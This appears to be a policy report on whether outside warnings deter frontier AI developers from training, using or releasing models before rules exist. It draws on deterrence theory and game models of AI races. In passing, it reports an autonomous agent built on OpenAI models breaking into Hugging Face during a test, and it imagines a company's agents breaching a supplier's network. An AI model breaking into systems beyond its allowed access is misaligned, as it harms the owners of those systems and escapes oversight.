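# Do outside warnings stop AI developers from moving first before rules are agreed?

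## What counts as a warning, a unilateral move and restraint

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026); Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build such models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A frontier developer can train a model, use it internally and sell access to it before a legislature has agreed on rules. In the meantime, scientists, evaluators, rivals, regulators and foreign governments can warn the company. Whether their warnings hold it back depends a good deal on what counts as a warning and what counts as holding back.

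### The position in early December 2026

The heads of several leading developers now say publicly that development should slow. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", in a post that the Financial Express reprinted in *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei, though Hassabis said the details needed work, as Das reported in *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (2026).

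None of this is a call to stop AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called a halt or a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and asked for slower progress through the most dangerous stretch. The same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) may surpass people, and also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". This position is usually called pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

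Talk about pacing is poor evidence that any developer has slowed down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff this autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

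The United States has no binding federal law written for frontier AI. AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that, as of 4 December 2026, several bills and drafts were moving around Congress without a clear consensus on what a final law would contain. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious ones that day: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats take over both chambers in January while Donald Trump stays in the White House, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), judged that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would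 get emergency halting powers almost immediately.

The president has not imposed duties on developers either. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Another order, of 29 September, places no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), and the accord that six technology companies signed with Trump that day is voluntary.

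Congress has set no duties for frontier AI developers as such, but officials can still use existing statutes against a particular company, with results that lawyers dispute. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, an older and general power, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation critical of this administration, calls the result "de facto licensing". The label has some support, because two weeks later OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) also records. However, a legal analysis at Just Security held that a permit system without plausible backing in statute would quickly fail in court.

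### Warnings, moves and holds

An external warning is a statement from outside the company that a planned step is dangerous or will bring a penalty. The more general the warning, the less we can learn from what companies did after it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the attempt to build superintelligence is comparable to Russian roulette. That is a warning, but it refers to no particular training run or launch, so nobody could say when a company had heeded or ignored it.

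A warning has force if its sender, eminent or not, can penalise a company that ignores it. The campaign group Irreplaceable, which began a seven-figure campaign in the first week of December for a halt to all frontier development, cannot penalise a developer that carries on, but the Commerce Department can. Force depends on the sender's position and hardly at all on the wording. The June message to OpenAI, for example, was worded as a request, and OpenAI described it as part of its continuing engagement with the government. But the government had just taken a rival's models off the market. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI took note of this, which is likely but is still an inference about motive.

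The consequences need not be legal. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, job candidates have a little influence over companies' safety practices.

A unilateral move is a step in training, internal use or release that a developer takes without the agreement of others who would bear its risks. A developer can make such a move openly and in good faith, and may even be right about the risk. The three kinds of step need separate treatment because a company can hold back on one while going ahead with another. Training produces new capabilities and a file of model weights that someone might steal. In internal use, the company puts the model to work, often on research into its successor. When AI systems build more capable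 systems, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Release gives outsiders access to the model.

Much lawmaking focuses on release and misses the other two. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order that the largest AI systems be slowed or shut down. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. The breach, however, began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

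Anthropic's recent conduct shows the same three-way split. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. When a model "advances the frontier", the company also now waits 14 days, as an experiment, before using it for research into better models. It has paused some launches too. A company can take any one of these steps without the others. For example, it can delay its next training run and still use its existing models for research.

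Each of them is a hold, meaning a pause, delay or restriction of training, internal use or release, whoever imposed it and whether or not a warning played a part. Anthropic's six weeks count as a hold, and so does the removal of its models in June, which the government forced.

From here on, "status quo" means how things will stand if a developer waits, including any loss of position to rivals, rather than how things stand today. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead waits six weeks, it loses about half that lead if its nearest rival keeps working at the same speed, but none if the rival waits too. The status quo therefore depends on what a company believes about its rivals, and it may have very little evidence for those beliefs. OpenAI says that it paused training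 and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards.

Warnings by a company's own staff are a border case, and this report uses them only as a comparison. Amodei's September essay, for example, came after public resignations by researchers with links to Anthropic, as The Tribune reported in *Must slow the pace down* (2026). People who have resigned are outside the company, but they still know what it was about to do. The company also needs its staff's labour, so the threat of further departures puts it under a pressure that few outsiders can apply. If a company listens to these warnings, that is only weak evidence that it would listen to a scientist at a university. A warning from an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing, employee-like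 access inside an AI company, counts as external because the evaluator answers to another organisation.

### Rules in force and rules with a date

The binding rules written for frontier models come from the European Union and American states. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) cited New York and California as states that had legislated on frontier models while the federal approach stayed voluntary. The table gives the main dates.

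| Law | Whom it binds, and to what | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Providers that place such models on the EU market; further duties where a model poses systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025; the European Commission's powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers: a published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | 1 January 2026 |
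| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers: safety protocols and incident reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers: audits | Audits from 2028 |

Whether a warning can be backed by a penalty depends on these dates. In the spring of 2026 the Commission could tell a developer that it was in breach of the Act, but it could not fine the developer until August. New York's officials are in a similar position this December, because the state's law has passed but does not bind anyone until January. A company that changes its plans now to prepare for that law is responding to the prospect of a penalty, which is a form of external warning even if no official has contacted the company.

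The state rules in the table may not last, because Congress can override state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas. Its revised form would displace only weaker state rules, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three leading bills would displace stronger ones. A White House body, the SI Force ("SI" for Super Intelligence), has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This deadline is not in the table because it comes from the executive, not a legislature.

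### When a warning has restrained a developer

It is tempting to see a warning, then a delay, and to conclude that the one produced the other. A stricter test asks for five things. A warning restrained a developer if:

1. the warning came before the decision;
2. the developer changed a known plan, one for which there is evidence from before the change;
3. the change cost the developer something, such as revenue, research time or part of its lead;
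4. no other cause suffices to explain the change;
5. the change lasted, at least until someone had dealt with the danger or the sender had withdrawn the warning.

The plan must be known, because otherwise a company could announce that it has given up something it never meant to do. The company must also lose something significant by holding back, so that empty gestures don't count. The restraint must last, because a company that waits until a rival launches, and then launches too, has only postponed its move. But most disputes will be about other possible causes of the restraint, and an invented case shows why.

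Suppose a developer announces on 1 March that it will release a model on 1 May. On 20 March an outside institute reports that the model can help a novice break into the control systems of a water plant, and urges the developer to wait. On 10 April the developer moves the release to 1 July. A rival launches in the meantime and takes some of the developer's customers. The developer repairs the fault, the institute tests the model again and is satisfied, and the developer releases it. If these are all the relevant facts, the warning restrained the developer.

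Suppose also that on 5 April, during an internal exercise, the company's own agents broke into a supplier's network, and the engineers needed ten weeks to find out how. The release would then have slipped to the summer even if the institute had written nothing. The dates an outsider can see and the loss of customers are unchanged, but they no longer support the inference that the warning caused the delay. The company may have learnt something from the accident that it would not have learnt from the institute.

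A chip shortage also weakens the inference that a warning caused a delay. If half of the processors needed to serve the model will not arrive until late June, the company cannot launch in May, whether or not it is worried about water plants. It also has a reason to cite the institute's report, because caution sounds better in an announcement than a late delivery. A company's own explanation is therefore weak evidence unless something else supports it. If the chips arrive early, on 1 June, and the company still waits until July, the shortage cannot explain that last month. It also cannot explain why the company would withhold the model from a handful of trial customers for whom it had enough chips all along. Details like these can partly restore the inference.

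The test is conservative and will miss some cases. If an accident and a warning were each enough to stop a release, the result is "not shown", which is different from "no effect". The test also misses developers that never make a plan because they foresee an outcry.

Anthropic's training delay, the most recent real case, shows how hard the test is to apply from outside. Many warnings preceded it, but the evidence for the original schedule is Amodei's own account, given on the day he disclosed the delay. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one was behind it. If true, that rules out the most obvious rival cause, but it leaves the company's own judgement and its wish to set an example while it argues for a law as possible causes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is sometimes forced to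 do the right or the wrong thing in ways that are not obvious. Six weeks is a real sacrifice if rivals are only months behind, yet Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have been alarmed. The delay runs until January, and Amodei says the company will extend it if safety progress by then falls short.

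## Theory: why an actor that cannot accept the status quo moves despite warnings

When Anthropic put off its training run, it must have thought it could tolerate the delay. An actor that thinks it cannot wait finds warnings harder to heed. Political scientists have studied such actors for decades in deterrence theory, which concerns how to prevent an act by convincing whoever is considering it that the harm to them will outweigh the benefit. They developed the theory for states with armies and nuclear weapons, but its central condition can also apply to a company.

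### The deterrence condition

An actor makes a unilateral move if

V(move) − q × C > V(wait)

Here V(move) is what the actor expects to gain from the move before any penalty, V(wait) is the value of holding back and keeping the status quo, C is the size of the penalty, and q is the actor's estimate of the chance that someone will impose it. A warning therefore deters the actor only if q > (V(move) − V(wait)) / C.

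Suppose that a developer values an early release at 20 and the penalty at 100. If waiting is worth 10, the warning deters the developer once q, the probability of the penalty, is above 10%. If waiting is worth −30, perhaps because a rival would take the developer's customers and best researchers, q must be above 50%. The threshold rises only because waiting has become worse. If waiting is worth less than −80, the developer will release even if the penalty is certain.

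A sender without force cannot impose C, but it can try to persuade the developer that the release is worth less than it thought, for example because an accident would ruin the product. It has to lower the developer's estimate by 10 points in the first case and by 50 in the second. A sender can also try to make waiting more attractive. If rivals agree to wait too, and V(wait) rises from −30 to 10, a one-in-ten chance of the penalty is again roughly enough to deter the developer.

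Threats may backfire if they also make waiting less attractive. Suppose our developer, for which waiting is worth 10, puts the chance of a penalty at 20%. Releasing is worth 0, so it waits. A regulator then doubles the chance to 40% and announces that every new model will need a licence from next year. The developer expects the licence to take so long that waiting is now worth −30. Releasing is worth −20, so it hurries to release before the rule starts. The American oil embargo of 1941 may have had a similar effect on Japan.

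### The dispute over deterrence failure

The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, sharp critics of deterrence theory, examined its usual assumptions in *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989). These include the assumptions that would-be aggressors are rational, take risks for gain and face no constraints at home. In their view, many leaders who start a conflict do so out of need, because they find the status quo intolerable for strategic or domestic reasons and fear what will happen if they do nothing. In the terms used above, V(wait) is very low for these leaders.

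Their second point is that leaders who feel they have to act tend to persuade themselves that the action will succeed, and then ignore warnings or explain them away. This lowers q, which is the actor's own estimate of the chance of a penalty. If waiting is worth −30 and the real chance of a penalty is 60%, the developer in our example should hold back, but it goes ahead if it convinces itself that the chance is only 30%.

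The two mechanisms can operate separately. In Lebow and Stein's reading, Egypt's leaders expected a heavy Israeli response in 1973 and attacked anyway. A clearer warning may correct a mistaken estimate of q, but it has no effect on an actor that already understands the threat and still prefers to take the risk.

Estimates of how often deterrence fails differ widely. Huth and Russett, in *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), tested a model of costs and benefits on 54 cases in which one state tried to protect another from attack. Deterrence succeeded more often if the two states had close economic and political ties and if the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no systematic difference. They later counted 34 successes in a set of 58 crises, almost 60%. Lebow and Stein, in *Deterrence* (1990), criticised the data behind such tests. They accepted only ten of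 the cases as real deterrence encounters, and at most two of those as successes.

Fearon (2002) points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that Huth and Russett used the same definition of success as Lebow and Stein. The two pairs disagreed about what proves that one side seriously meant to attack and the other to resist. Huth and Russett relied on public statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted documents and historical context, and threw out most of the cases for lack of them. Huth and Russett replied that judging true intentions requires fixed rules, set without regard to the known outcome, and that Lebow and Stein had no such rules.

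Fearon thinks the dispute over coding hides a selection effect, because the actors themselves decide which crises occur. In an invented example using the figures above, 90 of 100 developers value waiting at 10 and the other ten value it at −30. All of them expect from the start that an early release carries a 30% chance of the penalty. The 90 plan no early release, and only the ten desperate developers announce one. The regulator then sends those ten a stern warning, which raises the chance to 45%, and all ten go ahead. A historian would find ten serious warnings and ten failures, and would miss the 90 developers that the standing threat had already deterred.

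Now suppose that everyone expects only a 5% chance. All 100 announce a release. A weak warning raises the chance to 15%, and 90 of them withdraw. The weak warning therefore has a 90% success rate, compared with zero for the stern one. It did better only because most of those who received it were opportunists, whereas those who received the stern warning had all already decided to run the risk. Fearon argues that when Lebow and Stein discarded the cases with unconvincing threats, they kept the cases with the most determined challengers.

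This is a good reply to the claim that deterrence almost never works, but a much weaker one to the claim about desperate actors. On Fearon's own account, an actor that defies a well-known threat probably has strong motives, and a further threat at the last minute will probably fail. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett later found considerable support for hypotheses from deterrence theory in 97 encounters between great powers from 1816 to 1984. However, Signorino and Tarar (2006) caution that standard statistical models can give faulty results when actors base their choices on what they expect each other to do, as they usually do in a crisis.

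The same bias affects any list of confrontations between AI developers and those who warn them, because the companies that end up in public disputes are likely the ones that care most about going ahead.

### Why a sure loss invites a gamble

So far the actor has compared expected values, even if it got some of them wrong. Experiments suggest that people depart from this when they face losses. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) reports that people given hypothetical choices tended to avoid risk when they could have a sure gain, and to seek it when the alternative was a sure loss. The explanation is that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have or feel entitled to. Each further unit lost hurts a little less, so losing 100 feels less than twice as bad as losing 50.

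Suppose a developer will certainly lose 68 points of market position if it waits. If it releases its model, it has a 70% chance of losing 100 points through a penalty and a 30% chance of losing nothing. The expected loss from releasing the model is 70 points, so a developer that minimises expected losses waits.

A common way to model the feeling of loss is to raise the amount to the power of 0.88. The sure loss of 68 then feels like 41.0. The loss of 100 feels like 57.5, and 70% of that is 40.3. The gamble now looks slightly better, and the developer releases the model. (Losses also weigh more than gains in this theory, but the extra weight falls on both options here and cancels out.)

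The developer chooses differently if it sees the 100 points as something it might win rather than something it already has. The outcomes are the same as before, but waiting now counts as a sure gain of 32, and releasing as a 30% chance of gaining 100. With the same exponent, the sure gain is worth 21.1 and the gamble 17.3, so the developer waits. A company that sees its lead as something it already owns is therefore harder to restrain than one that sees it as a prize still to be won.

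The curve alone has a modest effect. With these numbers, it reverses the choice only if the sure loss is between about 67 and 70. The calculation also takes the probabilities at face value, but according to *Prospect Theory*, people generally give probabilities too little weight, which would make a 70% chance of a penalty even easier to accept. Very low probabilities are the exception, because people tend to give them too much weight. This may help those who warn of an unlikely catastrophe, since a 1% chance of ruin can worry a board more than it should.

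The evidence on loss framing comes from individuals answering questions about hypothetical choices. A board with lawyers and financial models may be less prone to taking bad risks to avoid a loss, or it may share a founder's sense of what the company is about to lose. Loss framing could plausibly explain why some developers would take a risk that is bad even by their own figures, but that is not evidence that any particular developer did so.

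### When both sides believe the warning

An actor can also ignore a warning that it fully believes. In an earlier article, *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He found two explanations. States may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get a better deal, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal that both want. The second is the commitment problem, and it can arise even if neither side has any secrets.

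The typical case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. According to Fearon, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no later attack. Powell (2006) generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts quickly by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

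His model can be adapted to two developers that share a market worth 100 a year. An all-out race between them would destroy 20 of this through accidents and waste, and the winner would keep the remaining 80 for good. Developer A is ahead and has a 60% chance of winning a race today, so racing now is worth 48 a year to A and 32 to B. If both hold back and split the market evenly, each gets 50, so both prefer the split.

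But B is building a data centre that will soon raise its chance of winning from 40% to 80%. A race would then be worth 64 a year to B, so B will accept no less, leaving A with 36. B may promise today to accept 50, and may even mean it, but nothing will make B keep that promise later. If A gives enough weight to later years, it prefers a race now, worth 48 a year, to a peace that later leaves it with 36. If the data centre would raise B's chance to only 60%, B could demand no more than 48, so A would keep 52 and would wait.

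Now suppose a scientist warns both developers that a race would be more destructive than they think. If they believe the warning, the deal becomes easier to keep because both have more to lose. But in this example, A prefers to wait only if the developers raise their estimate of the loss from 20 to about 29. If they raise it only to 25, they still race, even though they accept that a race would be worse than they had thought. These figures include only the damage to the two companies. Harm to the public doesn't change the calculation unless a court or a government makes the companies pay for it.

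A first-mover advantage creates a similar problem. A developer that keeps negotiating lets its rival move first, and Powell shows that this amounts to a shift of power in the rival's favour. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they more likely reduce the number of deals that can hold.

The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. This argument by analogy is stronger the more suddenly AI would shift the balance of power. If systems that improve their own successors can turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, the shift fits Powell's condition, but a slower transition leaves more room for deals.

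Outside warnings do little about the cause of a commitment problem. A rising actor can do more by limiting its own new strength. Fearon notes that this may be in the actor's interest if it avoids an attack. Developer B could delay the data centre or give A a share in it. An outsider that can enforce the deal would also solve the problem.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Even without the rivalry assumed so far, warnings can fail among developers that care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors, any one of which can take a step that affects them all. Each makes its own estimate of the step's overall value and acts if that estimate is positive. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so a harmful step will be taken if even one actor overestimates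 its value enough to think it good.

If each of N actors has an independent probability p of wrongly judging the step to be safe, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, even if none of them is reckless or greedy.

The chance that at least one of the five developers is wrong depends heavily on whether their mistakes are independent. Frontier developers read the same research and recruit from the same pool of people, so they probably share many of their mistakes. If they shared all of them, the chance would be 10%. The true figure lies between that and the figure for independent mistakes. Competition raises it. If a low V(wait) leads every developer to believe what it would like to believe, and each one's chance of error rises to 20%, the chance that at least one is wrong is 67%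 when mistakes are independent.

Warnings can correct the curse by spreading evidence. Suppose an outside laboratory finds a dangerous flaw and sends its data to all five developers, and each developer's chance of error falls from 10% to 2%. The chance that at least one of them takes the step then falls from 41% to just under 10%. If one developer does not read or believe the report, the chance is 17%. Reaching the initially most confident developer therefore matters most, but that developer is probably the least inclined to read the warning.

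A developer can also correct its judgment without new data about the danger by asking what it would mean if it were the only one that wanted to go ahead. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly lower their bids because the winner has often overestimated the prize. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, a lone actor should take any step that appears to have a net benefit. With two actors, each should require an apparent benefit of about half the typical error in their estimates, and with four, a benefit as large as the typical error. A message such as "four other companies could have released this and decided not to" is therefore an informative warning. The four companies' inaction would be much weaker evidence if they merely lacked the chips.

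Many warnings contain no such evidence, and a developer may then dismiss them as cheap talk, meaning statements that the sender loses nothing by making and would make whether or not they were true. A rival that is six months behind has a strong incentive to call the leader's next model dangerous. Fearon recounts that in July 1914 Russia's spoken warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. He argues that a signal is informative if sending it would hurt a bluffer more than a sender who means it. A rival would be more convincing if it stopped its own comparable work when it issued the warning, although a rival that needed a rest anyway would lose little by stopping.

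Warnings about AI can also be hard to support with evidence that is safe to publish. The best evidence that a model can help build a weapon may be a description of how it does so. If the sender withholds that description, the developer receives a conclusion without the reasons for it. Even when all the evidence is shared, people may still disagree because they started from different assumptions about how dangerous such systems are.

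The majority is not always right to hold back. If a step is beneficial, it helps that one bold actor can take it while the others hesitate. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity, which would discourage actors from acting alone. The curse also applies when a single actor can block a joint step. If a pause needs all five developers and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 41% chance of failing.

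### From states to companies

Fearon and Powell both build on the fact that states have no government above them. Two American developers do have one, so the commitment problem between them can in principle be solved, unlike the one between sovereign states. They can sign a contract and go to court if one of them breaks it, and Congress can bind both at once. For now the difference is smaller in practice, because Congress has not passed a law for frontier models, a court might treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a breach of antitrust law, and no American court can make a Chinese developer wait.

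A government can also penalise a company more easily than it can penalise another state. In June, the Commerce Department cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models without anything like a war. This makes C large and q credible, at least for steps that officials can observe, such as a release. They may never learn about internal use.

Courts are a weaker deterrent to the worst outcomes. Shareholders can normally lose only what they have invested, so the penalty cannot exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a release would do damage of 1,000 and there is a 10% chance that a court would hold the developer liable. If the company could pay in full, the expected penalty would be 100, more than enough to deter a developer that values the release at 20 and waiting at 10. If the company is worth only 50, the expected penalty is 5, and the developer goes ahead. For the richest technology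 companies, this limit matters only in a catastrophe, which is what many of the warnings are about.

In theory, investors could raise or lower the value of waiting, V(wait). They lower it if they desert a company that falls behind. They raise it if they fear an accident or hold shares in several developers, since one company's delay then partly benefits another in the same portfolio. A company that loses the race can still sell itself, and its staff can find work elsewhere. States have no such fallback, so the status quo should be easier for a company to accept than for a government that fears invasion or revolution. The exception is a founder who believes that a less careful rival would endanger everyone, for whom V(wait) may be as low as for any threatened state, regardless of the company's finances.

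A company's leader can also have different interests from the company. Powell shows that a state can go to war even though the status quo would be better for the country as a whole, if victory helps the ruling faction stay in power. A chief executive may be in the same position. For example, waiting might keep the company's value at 100 but lead the board to replace the chief executive, while a risky launch would reduce the expected value to 80 but let the chief executive stay. The launch would then be bad for the shareholders but good for the person who decides on it. A warning that appeals to the company's interests would not address the chief executive's reason for launching, so the sender would do better to warn the board.

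## Game models of AI races: when rational developers slow down

The deterrence condition takes V(wait) as given, although it depends on the decisions of rivals who face the same choice. Game models solve for all players' decisions together. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of an AI race that recent models still cite. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

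If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If μ is 2 and e is 1 (meaning that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster), two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With five teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

In this example, the risk rises as the two teams learn more. The paper's formulas give a risk of zero when neither team knows either's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each also knows the other's. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

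Extra teams can sometimes lower the risk. This can happen when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win a race with many teams. When enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

Each team in this model chooses only once, so none can slow down, watch what its rival does and then decide again. The model therefore leaves out the most obvious way two developers might restrain each other.

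### Two developers and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot strike while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate λ called the hazard. With time measured in years, a hazard of 0.2 means about an 18% chance of disaster during a year above the threshold.

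A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. A stream of profits that starts at 1, grows at rate x and faces a discount rate r is worth 1/(r − x). If both firms pace, moving at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no danger, so each firm's future is worth

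1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an extra discount rate:

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if its denominator is no larger, which means that

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The discount rate drops out, leaving the danger that firms avoid by pacing on the left-hand side and the growth they give up on the right.

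With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.4, pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the hazard is 0.2 or higher. If r is 0.5, pacing is worth 3.3 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing is worth 5 times that profit at a hazard of 0.1, 3.3 times at 0.2, and 2.5 times at 0.3.

### When both prefer to pace but race anyway

A firm cannot choose joint pacing by itself, so the comparison is not enough to predict what the firms will do. The theorem in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 0.5 when α is 1 and β is 0.6.

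| Hazard | General condition | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | λ < (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; firms tied at the threshold never settle into permanent pacing |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.5 | λ > (1 − g)α | Pacing; constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is the one just derived. The upper cutoff comes from a firm's best response to a rival that will race whatever happens. If both firms slow down, each loses some growth, but its rival's slower growth partly offsets the loss. A firm that slows down alone loses just as much growth without this offset, so the danger must be greater for slowing down to be worthwhile. When only one firm slows down, the safe period also lasts only until the rival passes the threshold.

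In Fudenberg and Koh's example from the middle region, a leader at the threshold can race at once, or it can pace until its rival, which races throughout, catches up and then race again. Racing at once earns the leader 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, and pacing first earns 0.3396. The gap is only 1.5%, so a small penalty for racing or a small reward for slowing down would have changed the leader's decision.

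AI executives have described their own position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable deal was very hard to get.

The theorem covers strategies that depend only on how far each firm and the threshold have advanced. If firms can also react to past behaviour, both can pace while threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. In the middle region the threat is credible, because racing is an equilibrium there. In the low-hazard region, racing is the only possible outcome if the firms discount the future heavily enough.

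Where the firms start also matters. Suppose they are tied and already past the threshold, with a hazard of 0.3. Using the figures above and r = 0.5, they will stop and let safety catch up only if they are less than about four months of full-speed development past the threshold. If they are further ahead, they keep racing, because the wait would last more than seven months and their existing models would remain dangerous throughout. At a hazard of 0.4, the limit is about six months. Two firms that would have heeded an early warning may therefore ignore a late one.

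Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and from 0.5 to 0.25, because firms that pace can move faster. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium when the hazard is low enough, however close g comes to full speed.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

In the game so far, each firm immediately sees how fast the other is moving. In practice, a frontier developer can use a much better model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag L between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

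In the numerical example, no pact to pace holds when the hazard is below 0.2, however short the lag. At a hazard of 0.25, a pact holds only if the lag is shorter than about seven months, and at 0.3 the limit is about 14 months. From 0.5 upwards, a pact can hold with any lag. Because a shorter lag can make a pact possible, developers may gain by revealing their internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator.

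This version assumes that internal models create neither profit nor risk until the firm deploys them. That is doubtful, because the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model. If internal use is also dangerous, a firm that races in secret bears some risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival would then face a danger it could not see.

The finding that openness helps seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which information about a close rival gave teams a reason to cut safety. The results differ because teams in that model could not use what they learned to detect and respond to a broken promise.

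Even when firms can respond, more openness is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped, and each thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If they trust each other too little, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

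In this model, faster news gives a firm more reason to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop, and if both firms wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only further improvement restores it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, concludes that a slowdown needs both openness about AI development and tools to verify what companies report. That is a reasonable goal, but a partial improvement in monitoring could make a slowdown harder to achieve.

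### How much the contest adds

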